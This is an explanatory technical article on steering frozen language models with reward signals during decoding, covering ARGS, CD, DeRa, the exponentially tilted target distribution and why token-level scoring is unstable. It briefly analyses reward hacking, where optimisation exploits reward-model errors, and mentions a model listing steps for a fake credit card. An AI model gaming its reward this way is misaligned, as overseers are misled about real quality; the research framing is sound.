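# Controlled decoding: steering a frozen language model with a reward signal, and where it becomes unstable

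## What it means to steer a frozen model with a reward

Controlled decoding changes what a language model writes without changing the model. A language model builds text one small piece at a time, and before each piece it assigns a probability to everything that could come next. A separate program, the scorer, rates the likeliest continuations, and its ratings raise or lower their probabilities before one is chosen. The language model is called the frozen model or base model because its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. The method is also called reward-guided decoding because the scorer is usually based on a reward, a number meant to express how good a text is. Researchers have used it to make text less toxic, control its tone and bring it closer to what human raters prefer. They usually choose it because retraining the model is expensive.

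To see how a single step works, suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a white shirt, and the model has written "You should gently" so far. We'll assume only three words can come next, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Next word | Frozen model's probability | Scorer's reward | Steered probability, λ = 1 | Steered probability, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rub | 0.50 | −1 | 0.14 | 0.004 |
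| blot | 0.30 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| soak | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

To fill the last two columns, the decoder multiplies each probability by exp(λ × reward) and divides by the total so that the three numbers add up to 1. The reward weight λ sets how strongly the scorer counts. (Papers write it w, β or 1/β; λ stands for all of these below.) At λ = 0 every factor equals 1, so the frozen model's probabilities are unchanged. At λ = 1 "blot" becomes more likely than "rub", and at λ = 3 the probability of "rub" is close to 0. The decoder then picks a word, appends it and starts the next step. Both the frozen model and the scorer take the text written so far, the prefix, as input, so changing one word changes the input for every later step.

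In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give this multiplication as the general form of token-by-token steering and note that the methods differ mainly in how they obtain the score. Much of the difficulty is in obtaining it, because the scorer must rate an unfinished answer, while people normally judge finished ones.

### Tokens, logits and sampling

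The pieces of text are tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. For each token v in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit z(v), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u.

Adding an amount to a token's logit multiplies its unnormalized probability by the exponential of that amount. A reward can therefore steer a frozen model by adding λ · r(v) to each token's logit z(v) before the softmax, where r(v) is the token's reward and λ sets the steering strength. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) does this for the k tokens with the largest logits. Adding the same constant to every candidate's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between rewards matter.

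A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so decoders rate only a shortlist. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, rate the 200 most likely tokens at each step. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, found only slight differences between shortlists of 10 and 40. A token outside the shortlist cannot appear, however high its reward would be. Yang and Klein give this as one reason their method cannot guarantee the property they steer for.

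Once the probabilities are fixed, a decoding rule picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, so in principle it gives the same text on every run. Top-k sampling samples from the k most likely tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Temperature, written τ, divides the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. At τ = 0.5, the unsteered probability of "rub" rises from 0.50 to 0.66, and as τ approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

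Temperature also affects how strongly the reward steers the model, even when the reward weight λ stays the same. The sampling variant of ARGS divides the sum of the model's score and the weighted reward by the temperature τ, so τ = 0.5 doubles both terms. With otherwise identical settings, Khanov and colleagues got a higher average reward from greedy selection than from sampling at τ = 0.7 (6.87 against 6.56), but less varied wording (0.670 against 0.772 on a score that falls with repeated phrases).

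### How training uses human judgements

Controlled decoding takes its reward, and often its frozen model, from the procedures it competes with. Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on examples of good answers, still by next-token prediction. Khanov and colleagues, for instance, trained LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, for one pass on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF. This dataset pairs each conversation with two possible replies and records which one crowd workers found more helpful and harmless. SFT uses only the good answers, so its data doesn't mark any answer as worse than another.

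A reward model uses the comparison itself. As Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out, writing text has no built-in reward of the kind that winning a game supplies, so the reward has to come from data. The standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimises

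loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

If both answers get the same reward, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, σ gives 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. (The formula in the ARGS paper lacks the minus sign, and minimising it as printed would train the model to favour the rejected answers.) The ARGS reward model picked the human-preferred answer in 74.58 per cent of validation pairs, and a decoder that follows it inherits its errors on the other quarter.

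Raising the reward can carry the text a long way from anything the original model would plausibly write. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a steered distribution q and a frozen distribution p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v)).

If the frozen model gives two possible outcomes a probability of 0.5 each and steering moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2) = 0.37. If the frozen model instead gives them 0.99 and 0.01 and steering moves both to 0.5, the divergence is 1.61, more than four times as large, because the steered model often produces an outcome that the frozen model almost never would.

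The divergences of the individual steps add up over a whole answer, so about 27 steps of 0.37 give a total of 10. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares methods only at values below 10, because steered models show significant signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point. Drawing 16 complete answers from the frozen model and keeping the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-K, has a divergence of at most 1.84 by the bound the paper uses. Divergence measures how far the output has moved from the frozen model's, but not whether it has improved.

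The classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human preferences with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Training starts from a copy of the SFT model. The copy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the copy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If π is the copy and π₀ is the SFT model, the goal is to maximise the average reward minus (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π₀), so a large λ means a weak penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the output from collapsing into a few high-reward answers. The procedure takes a lot of computation because it involves several models and needs fresh samples throughout training.

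Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues propose, needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. PPO's objective has a known best solution, in which the reward of an answer equals (1/λ) times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a constant for the prompt. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss makes the constant cancel and leaves

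loss = −log σ( (1/λ) · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] ).

The DPO loss falls when training raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the starting model, by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. This makes training a classification problem on a fixed set of answer pairs. The DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. PPO and DPO store the preference in the model's weights, whereas controlled decoding keeps it in a separate scorer.

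### From attribute classifiers to reward models

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) traces the practice of adjusting word scores during decoding back to at least 2017. The paper's own system, PPLM, steered for attributes such as topic and sentiment. At each step it used a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier to push the internal activations of GPT-2, an OpenAI model, towards the attribute. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) replaced the classifier with a small language model that computes each step twice, once for the wanted attribute and once for its opposite. Comparing the two results gives a score for every token in the vocabulary at once, and GeDi ran more than 30 times faster than PPLM. FUDGE (2021) uses a classifier that estimates from a prefix whether the finished text will have the attribute. In 2023 Deng and Raffel replaced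 the attribute's probability with a reward between 0 and 1. They tested their method, RAD, on models of up to 65 billion parameters, whereas work in this literature typically uses models of 8 billion or fewer. Their reward models learned from toxicity ratings and from film and product reviews, not from choices between two answers. CD, which Mudgal and colleagues first posted in 2023, and ARGS (2024) introduced reward models trained on such choices, the kind of data that PPO relies on.

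### Four meanings of "unstable"

People call a steered model unstable for four different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The most visible problem is incoherence: the text repeats itself, breaks off mid-thought or wanders away from the question. Dathathri and colleagues warned in 2019 that steering without a check soon produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", as the text becomes improbable under the language model. Khanov and colleagues saw a milder version, in which coherence stayed close to that of ordinary greedy decoding when the reward weight λ was 0.5 or 1 and dropped when λ became too large. Their measure compares numerical representations of the prompt and the answer, so it reflects relevance better than fluency, and a repetitive answer that keeps to the topic could still score well.

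Sensitivity to the reward weight λ is a separate problem, and you can't detect it from a single output. In the wine stain example, a greedy decoder writes "rub" at λ = 0.25 and "blot" at λ = 0.26, because the two words' combined scores cross between those weights. Everything after that word then follows from a different prefix. If the decoder samples instead, the same increase in λ raises the odds of "blot" over "rub" by only 2 per cent. Both greedy outputs may be coherent, but a builder who has tested one weight learns little about nearby weights.

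Failure to transfer means that a method works with one reward or base model and fails with another. On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, Khanov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare ARGS with greedy decoding from the same LLaMA-7B model, and ARGS won or tied 64.33 per cent of the time. Chittepu and colleagues later used rewards from a safety dataset to run ARGS on Llama-3.2-3B, along with PARGS, a related method that Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. A separate reward model scored both methods below the unsteered SFT model on helpfulness but above it on harmlessness. The earlier success did not carry over, but the two studies differ in base model, reward, prompts and judge, so the comparison does not show which change was responsible.

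In reward hacking, the reward rises while the quality it stands for falls. Sun and van der Schaar attribute this to strong optimisation exploiting the errors that any learned reward model contains. Detecting it requires a second judge that was not used for steering. The results for ARGS show how easily reward hacking can be confused with the other problems. Khanov and colleagues measured average reward with the same reward model they used for steering, and found that it rose with λ up to a point and then declined. The decline cannot be reward hacking, because the reward itself fell. They suspect that a high λ favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole answer. The rise before the peak does not rule out reward hacking.

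Papers on fine-tuning use "unstable" in yet another way, to describe the training procedure. Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "often unstable" in this sense. Khanov and colleagues present ARGS as a way to avoid unstable PPO training. ARGS does remove that stage, but that doesn't show that the decoded text is coherent, predictable or good.

### Two senses of "without fine-tuning"

Advocates of controlled decoding often say that it works without fine-tuning, usually meaning that the frozen model has had SFT but no preference optimisation such as PPO or DPO. The main experiments in ARGS use such a model, as do those of Chittepu and colleagues, who first fine-tuned their models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. In ARGS, SFT used the preferred responses from the preference dataset, so the weights already held some information about what people chose before steering began. The reward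 model was a fine-tuned copy of the SFT model. Khanov and colleagues repeated the ARGS test on the original LLaMA-7B and report similar improvements.

In the stricter sense, a frozen model has had no fine-tuning at all, so the reward at decoding time is the only adaptation. This is called reward-only decoding. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, tested it on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters straight from pre-training. Their method redraws the later part of an answer several times and uses a reward model to decide whether to keep each new version. The obstacle is that such models tend to continue a question as if it were any other text instead of answering it. On 500 mathematics problems, only 3.5 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs contained a final answer in the required box. Steering raised this to 31 per cent, but the share of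 correct answers rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, steering raised the same model's share of correct answers from 4.8 to 13.6 per cent.

Here the reward mostly corrected the form of the answers, and SFT gave it a better model to steer. Some base models start higher. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base solved 69 per cent of the problems with no SFT or steering, and 79 per cent when Wang and colleagues steered it. The results of reward-only decoding therefore depend heavily on what the model learned in pre-training.

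## The distribution the decoder aims at, and why token-by-token sampling only approximates it

A steered decoder has to raise the reward without drifting far from what the frozen model would write, so it can start from the same objective as PPO. Fix a prompt. Let p(y) be the frozen model's probability of a complete answer y, let r(y) be the reward of that answer, and let q be any distribution over complete answers. The aim is to find the q that maximises

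J(q) = (average of r(y) when q writes the answers) − (1/λ) · KL(q ‖ p).

### The best distribution over whole answers

The maximum has a formula. The best distribution is

p*(y) = p(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y′) · exp(λ · r(y′)) and the sum runs over all possible answers y′.

This is the same calculation as in the wine stain example, applied to whole answers instead of single words. Statisticians call p* an exponentially tilted version of p.

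To see why it is the best, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = (1/λ) · [log(p*(y)/p(y)) + log Z]. Put this into J(q). The p(y) in the reward cancels against the p(y) in the KL penalty, and what remains is

J(q) = (1/λ) · [log Z − KL(q ‖ p*)].

Only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is largest when q equals p*. A decoder that produces a different distribution q falls short of that maximum by exactly (1/λ) · KL(q ‖ p*). *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses the same identity.

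The target p* depends on the frozen model's probabilities as well as the reward, which can be a drawback. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) points out that even p* can favour an answer with a lower reward over one with a higher reward. Suppose the frozen model gives one answer a probability of 0.09 and another 0.01, and their rewards are 1 and 2. At λ = 1 the first answer is still 3.3 times as likely as the second, and the second becomes more likely only when λ exceeds about 2.2. This happens even though the reward model has made no mistake, because a large enough gap in the frozen model's probabilities outweighs the difference in reward.

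### Why a decoder cannot sample from it exactly

The sum Z has one term for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens, and each would need its own reward. Z cancels from the ratio of two finished answers' probabilities, so they can be compared without computing it. But generating an answer from left to right requires similar sums, because the correct probability for the first token depends on every answer that could begin with it.

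Write s for a prefix and sv for the same prefix with the token v added. Adding up p* over all the answers that begin with s gives p(s) · W(s) / Z, where

W(s) = the average of exp(λ · r(y)) over all the ways the frozen model could complete s.

The average counts each completion in proportion to its probability under the frozen model. The exact probability of the next token is the total for sv divided by the total for s:

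p*(v | s) = p(v | s) · W(sv) / W(s).

Z has cancelled, and W(s) is the same for every candidate token, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The remaining difficulty is computing W(sv), because the number of terms in the sums behind it grows exponentially with the length of the answer, as Rashid and colleagues note. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) write the same target as a rule for guiding a frozen model. They attribute the difficulty to the reward model, which scores complete answers, not individual next tokens.

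The scaled logarithm S(s) = (1/λ) · log W(s), called a soft value in reinforcement learning, is easier to interpret than W. By the identity for J, applied only to answers that begin with s, S(s) is the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty that any way of continuing from s can reach. An exact decoder adds λ · S(sv) to the frozen model's log-probability for v. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) shows that, under p*, the logarithm of the token's new probability over its old one therefore equals λ · [S(sv) − S(s)]. Over a whole answer, these differences add up to λ · r(y) − log Z. A scorer obtained another way need not satisfy the single-token equation, even if its ratings look sensible.

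The requirement is older than reward-guided decoding. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) states it for sequence prediction in general, as a recursion that token scores must satisfy to reproduce a target distribution over whole sequences. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) apply the same recursion to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They call W a twist function and train networks to approximate it, for use in sampling methods that get closer to p* than choosing one token at a time.

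Attribute classifiers are a special case in which W is a probability. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer has some attribute, such as politeness, and λ = 1, then exp(λ · r(y)) is that probability, and W(s) is the chance that an answer beginning with s will turn out polite. FUDGE trains its classifier to estimate this chance from a prefix, so its rule would be exact with a perfect classifier. This is no longer true when λ is raised above 1. At λ = 2, for example, the exact weight is the average of the squared probabilities, but squaring the classifier's output gives the square of the average.

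### CD's objective for one token at a time

Mudgal and colleagues avoid the sum over answers by posing a smaller problem. Their value function V(s) is the average final reward if the frozen model finishes the answer from s by itself. At each step, CD looks for the distribution over the next token that maximises

λ · (average of V(sv) − V(s)) − KL(new next-token distribution ‖ frozen next-token distribution).

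Their Theorem 2.1 says that this problem has a unique solution, which gives each token a probability proportional to

p(v | s) · exp(λ · V(sv)).

The proof uses the same rearrangement as for whole answers, applied to a single token. The normalising sum now runs over the vocabulary, so it can be computed.

The two rules differ in the order of two operations. The exact rule exponentiates the reward of each completion and then averages, while CD averages the rewards and then exponentiates. Because the exponential function curves upwards, the exact weight is at least as large as CD's, and the difference grows with the spread of rewards among the possible completions.

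The difference comes from how V and S treat the rest of the answer. V(sv) is the average reward if steering stops after v, whereas S(sv) is the average reward if steering continues, minus the KL penalty for that steering. A decoder that follows CD's rule steers at every step, so V describes a continuation that the decoder won't produce. Applying the KL penalty token by token doesn't cause the difference. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) shows that the expected divergences of the single tokens add up to the divergence of the whole sequence, provided the same distribution generates the text throughout.

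Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is "more restrictive than the sequence-level RL" behind RLHF and DPO. They also point out that measuring divergence over whole answers, as they do in their experiments, favours methods that optimise that divergence directly. Rashid and colleagues also observe that CD's token rule differs from what the whole-answer distribution implies for a single token.

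*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) states the objective over whole answers, but the token-level solution it presents weights each token by the exponential of its expected future reward. That rule solves the whole-answer problem only in special cases. CD's version still has a practical advantage, because V doesn't depend on λ. One trained value function therefore works for every reward weight, while the exact weights change whenever λ does.

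### An illustration with two tokens

As an invented example, suppose an answer can begin with token A or token B, and the frozen model gives each a probability of 0.5. After B, the reward is always 0.5. After A, one more token makes the reward either +2 or −2, and the two are equally likely under the frozen model. The reward weight is 2.

The whole-answer solution uses the average of the exponentials, which is (e⁴ + e⁻⁴)/2 = 27.3 after A and e¹ = 2.72 after B. The chance of A is therefore 27.3 / (27.3 + 2.72), or 91 per cent.

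CD's rule averages the rewards before exponentiating. V is 0 after A and 0.5 after B, so the weights are e⁰ = 1 and e¹ = 2.72, and the chance of A is 27 per cent.

The two rules favour different first tokens because they treat the second step differently. If the answer starts with A, both decoders can use the reward of each possible ending at the second step, and they choose the good one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The average reward after A is then almost 2, and subtracting the penalty for departing from the frozen model leaves a soft value of 1.65, well above the 0.5 after B. CD's value function instead gives the two endings after A equal weight, because it assumes that the frozen model, which is equally likely to write either, will finish the answer.

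Increasing the reward weight doesn't repair the mistake:

| λ | Chance of A, whole-answer solution | Chance of A, CD's rule | Average reward, whole-answer solution | Average reward, CD's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 49% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 44% | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 70% | 38% | 1.49 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 91% | 27% | 1.86 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 12% | 1.99 | 0.68 |

Under CD's rule the average reward peaks near λ = 0.9 and then falls towards 0.5, because a larger weight pushes the decoder harder towards B. The illustration shows that average reward can fall as λ grows even when the reward and the value function contain no errors. Khanov and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in ARGS, but the illustration doesn't explain their result because their method scores prefixes differently.

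### When the difference is small

For small λ, the soft value is close to the average reward plus (λ/2) times the variance of the rewards that could follow. The log of the exact weight therefore exceeds the log of CD's weight by about λ²/2 times that variance. At λ = 0.1 the excess for token A is 0.02, which hardly matters. The two rules also agree when the rewards vary little, and they coincide on the last token, when nothing is left to vary. Even a large variance does no harm if it is the same after each candidate, because it then raises every score by the same amount.

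Ordinary temperature sampling has a similar gap. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that sharpening a distribution over whole answers differs from sharpening each token's distribution. It finds that sampling token by token comes close when the correction for the rest of the answer varies little from one candidate token to the next. Its main result is an exact token rule for tasks with a pass-or-fail check at the end, such as code that must pass its tests. The rule uses a quantity like S, computed backwards from the end of the answer. The working decoder approximates this calculation with a short lookahead, and it was the best method in 16 of 18 settings on two code-generation benchmarks with three models.

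With a pass-or-fail reward, the formulas for W and V differ less severely than they did for tokens A and B. If a candidate leads to a pass with probability u, its exact weight is 1 + u · (e^λ − 1) and its CD weight is e^(λu). Both weights rise with u, so the two rules always rank tokens in the same order. At λ = 5, a token with u = 0.5 gets 4.7 times the weight of one with u = 0.1 under the exact rule and 7.4 times under CD's. Here CD's rule steers more strongly than the target distribution requires, whereas it steered too weakly toward token A.

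### Fine-tuning aims at the same distribution

PPO and DPO both approach the target p* by changing the model's weights. Since J(q) equals (1/λ) · [log Z − KL(q ‖ p*)], a PPO run that increases J reduces the divergence between the tuned model and p*. Zhao and colleagues list PPO's training loss in this form. The DPO loss comes from the formula for p*.

A tuned model doesn't need to compute Z because its next-token probabilities always add up to 1. If training reached p*, those probabilities would already include the factors W(sv)/W(s). In effect, training estimates the sums in advance and stores the result in the weights.

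A fine-tuned model also only approximates p*. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent p*, and training may stop short of the best weights. Zhao and colleagues add that the direction of PPO's divergence can make a model drop whole groups of answers that are probable under p*. This divergence penalizes a model heavily for producing answers that are improbable under p*, but only mildly for omitting probable ones. Comparing a steered decoder with a fine-tuned model therefore means comparing two approximations to the same distribution, provided both use the same reward and the same λ.

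Both token-level and whole-answer objectives can be used for either decoding or training. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes the model's weights, as DPO does, but applies an objective and a KL penalty to each token. Its solution, like CD's, depends on a value estimated under the reference model.

### Changing the strength after training

The formula for p* also relates models fine-tuned with different reward weights. Normally a developer has to train a separate model for each weight. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that the models for other weights can be derived from one trained model, and calls the resulting method DeRa.

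Suppose training at reward weight λ has produced a model a that matches its target exactly. The ratio a(y)/p(y) is then proportional to exp(λ · r(y)). Raising the ratio to the power m gives exp(mλ · r(y)), so

p(y) · (a(y)/p(y))^m, divided by its sum over all answers,

is the target for the weight mλ. The reward itself no longer appears in the formula. Every model in the family is a mixture of the frozen model and the one aligned model, and m sets the proportions. (Liu and colleagues write λ for this mixing weight, which is easy to confuse with the reward weight.)

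The sum over all answers is still out of reach, so DeRa mixes the two models at each token. It runs both on the same prefix and samples from the softmax of

m · (aligned model's logits) + (1 − m) · (frozen model's logits).

DeRa matches the frozen model exactly at m = 0 and the aligned model exactly at m = 1, and is an approximation at other values of m. In the illustration, suppose the aligned model was trained perfectly at λ = 1, so that it chooses A 70 per cent of the time, and m is set to 2 to imitate λ = 2. DeRa then chooses A 84 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the exact solution and 27 per cent for CD's rule. DeRa does better than CD here because the aligned model's probability for A already takes later steering into account, though only at λ = 1.

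Liu and colleagues compared DeRa's approximation with retraining on T5-small, using a reward for summaries whose length fell within a set range. As they raised the strength, the reward rose similarly for DeRa and the retrained models, and the two produced similar length distributions. The quality of the summaries fell as the length reward rose, so approximating the target accurately does not prevent a poor reward from making the output worse.

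They also applied DeRa to Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and asked it how to make a fake credit card. At m = 0 it listed the steps. At m = 1/6 it declined to condone crime but offered a general overview, and at m = 1 it advised strongly against the idea. At m = 10 it still gave a warning, but words ran together and the text began to lose coherence. At that setting, the mixed logits are ten times the aligned model's minus nine times the frozen model's, which magnifies every difference between the two, including differences unrelated to the reward. This one example can't show how much of the incoherence comes from mixing token by token and how much from using a reward weight ten times the aligned model's.

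DeRa needs an already fine-tuned model, and running two models doubles the time and memory of decoding. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this overhead but worsens the results. Liu and colleagues also suggest using DeRa to find a good strength and then retraining once at that strength.

### How large the gap is in practice

Hamidieh and colleagues directly measured the difference between token-by-token mixing and the whole-answer formula. They extended the idea behind DeRa to several models, each trained from the small model Qwen3-0.6B on a different reward, and used a weighted mixture of them to predict what training on a combined reward would produce. The rewards were simple measures of text, such as formality or vocabulary diversity.

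Their decoder normalises at every token, and the product of its normalising constants along an answer shows how much more or less probable the whole-answer formula would make that answer. With this factor they could reweight the decoder's samples to represent the exact mixture. They drew 64 answers of up to 96 tokens for each of 16 prompts, using mixtures of two, four and eight models at two strengths each. The divergence between the decoder and the exact mixture ranged from 0.62 to 2.72 and grew with the number of models and with the strength. The largest value exceeds the upper bound on the divergence of best-of-16 from the frozen model.

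Correcting the samples moved the average reward by at most 0.03 of a standard deviation in any of the six settings. The correction was least reliable where the divergence was largest, because the effective sample size there was only about a tenth of the number of answers drawn. Rewards like formality also build up gradually over a text, so a single late token rarely decides them. This makes the test easier than the token A example, where the reward depended entirely on the ending. The scores also came from fine-tuned models rather than a value function, so the result is only weak evidence of the size of CD's error.

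Hamidieh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model on each combined reward, then compared the token-by-token decoder and the exact mixture with that model. The decoder was closer to the trained model in all six settings, and the difference was statistically significant in five. In these tests, the decoder's errors did not take it further from the trained model, which is itself an approximation to p*.

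## Scoring unfinished text with a reward model trained on finished answers

An exact decoder needs to predict, for every candidate token, how good the finished answer is likely to be. Training a separate scorer to make that prediction takes time and data. ARGS skips this training and instead uses an ordinary reward model's score for the unfinished text as the prediction.

### ARGS step by step

To write one token, ARGS goes through these steps:

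1. Run the frozen model on the prompt and prefix, and keep the k tokens with the highest probability.
2. Append each of these tokens to the prefix, which gives k slightly longer texts.
3. Run the reward model on each text to get k rewards.
4. Multiply each reward by λ and add the frozen model's own score for the token.
5. Pick the token with the highest total, or sample from the softmax of the totals.
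6. Append the picked token to the prefix and start again, until the answer reaches a set length.

The frozen model's own score in step 4 can be a logit or a log-probability, since the two differ only by a constant.

In the wine stain example, the reward model scores "You should gently rub", "You should gently blot" and "You should gently soak". With rewards of −1, 1 and 0.5 and λ = 1.5, the totals are −2.19 for "rub", 0.30 for "blot" and −0.86 for "soak". The greedy version writes "blot". The sampling version, at a temperature of 1, writes "blot" 72 per cent of the time, "soak" 23 per cent and "rub" 6 per cent. The next step compares continuations of "You should gently blot".

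For LLaMA-7B, Khanov and colleagues set k to 10 and λ to 1.5, the values that gave the highest average reward on validation prompts, and capped answers at 128 tokens. An answer could therefore require 1,280 reward scores, nearly all of them for unfinished text, although they had trained the reward model only on complete replies.

ARGS nevertheless raised the average reward by 19.56 per cent over greedy decoding from the same frozen model. In the greedy response to a prompt about setting up a musical Christmas light show, the question of how many strings of lights the user wanted to connect appeared three times. The ARGS response suggested types of lights, power strips and a test run.

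### Why the scores can be meaningless

The Bradley-Terry loss compares only finished answers, so training does not directly determine any prefix's score. Rashid and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that a reward model can minimise this loss and still give a prefix any score.

Their proof splits the reward of a text into contributions from its tokens, so that a prefix's score is the sum of the contributions so far. Training determines the sum for a whole answer, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. It doesn't determine how that sum divides among the tokens. Suppose a four-token answer has a reward of 3. The following divisions all fit the training data equally well:

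| Contributions of the four tokens | Score after token 1 | After token 2 | After token 3 | After token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5, −4, −2, 4 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The top row is the extreme case that Rashid and colleagues describe. If every prefix scores 0, a decoder adds nothing to any candidate until the last position, so it samples exactly as the frozen model would up to that point and steers only the final token. A model tuned with PPO or DPO, by contrast, generally changes its probabilities at every position.

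In the earlier illustration with tokens A and B, such a scorer rates both tokens equally, so the decoder starts with A half the time. At λ = 2 its average reward is 1.25, below the 1.86 of the whole-answer solution but above the 0.90 of CD's rule, which steered away from A. The last token can make up for a poor start here only because the illustration makes the whole reward depend on it, whereas in a 100-word answer the last token can rarely change much.

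Theorem 1 describes what the loss permits, but a trained network's scores for prefixes are unlikely to be as arbitrary as the theorem allows. Preference data include short answers, and a network that has learned to rate them will score a prefix by much the same criteria. The reward model in ARGS cannot have scored every prefix zero, because its scores raised the average reward by a fifth.

Rashid and colleagues also found gains from ARGS. On summaries of Reddit posts by GPT-2-large, its average reward was 1.57, against −0.11 for ordinary top-k sampling, with standard errors below 0.3. On HH-RLHF dialogues with Llama-2-7B it scored −0.97 against −1.42, and on UltraFeedback, a set of instructions with AI-rated answers, it scored 0.01 against −0.18 with Zephyr-7B. Only the summarisation gain is large compared with its error, and some of it may come from greedy selection, since the baseline sampled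 its tokens. The scores came from a reward model trained on finished answers, so these results show that ARGS can find text that such a model rates highly, but not that people would prefer it.

The reward model is more likely to score a prefix as if it were the whole answer than to score it arbitrarily. For example, "You should gently blot" is a good start but a poor complete reply. If the model treats it as complete, it will penalise it for stopping too soon, and may favour a token that makes the text look finished, such as a full stop, over one that leads to a better answer.

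### From unreliable scores to noisy guidance

Rewards affect the choice of candidate only through their differences, so an error in the prefix scores does harm when it differs between candidates. If a reward model lowers the scores of nine candidates because the text is incomplete, but not the score of a tenth, the error pushes the decoder toward the tenth.

The exponential then magnifies the error. At λ = 1.5, an error of 1 point in a token's favor multiplies its odds by 4.5, and an error of 2 points multiplies them by 20, which is enough to make the token as likely as one that the frozen model considers 20 times as likely. If the favored token fits the sentence badly, the text loses fluency.

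Comparing several candidate tokens makes the problem worse, because the decoder tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and equally likely under the frozen model, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten scores will then be about 1.5 points too high on average, and the greedy version of ARGS always picks that token. It repeats this at each position, and every pick affects later steps.

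Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, tracked a reward model's score through finished answers. In one answer, Llama-3-8B explained how to estimate the variance of a variable, and a reward model built on Llama 3 scored it. The score fell by 6.13 after the sentence "To estimate the variance of a variable, you can use the following formula:". It rose by 0.56 when the formula appeared and by 4.12 when the answer began to explain the symbols. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to an abrupt introduction of the formula. It would be explained equally well if the reward model scored the prefix as a complete reply, since an answer that ends there never gives the formula. But this explanation doesn't fit another answer, about Python, in which the line "Example:" raised the score by 3.05.

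Large changes in score are not proof of error, however, because even a perfect value function changes when the text settles something that was still open. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example with a reward model built on Qwen3-32B and designed to score unfinished text consistently. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the score drops when the answer begins "It is" and rises sharply at "Rome". If the answer continues with "also known as The Eternal City", the score drops at first, then partly recovers once the added fact proves correct. The score also drops if the answer continues with "also known as The City of Love".

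A value function V(s) is the average of V(sv) over the tokens v that the frozen model might write next, so its expected change at each step is zero. A score that regularly drops before a formula and recovers after it violates this property, because the recovery is predictable. Testing for such a pattern takes many answers, and Qiu and colleagues show sentence-by-sentence changes for only two.

### Measurements of prefix scores against the final reward

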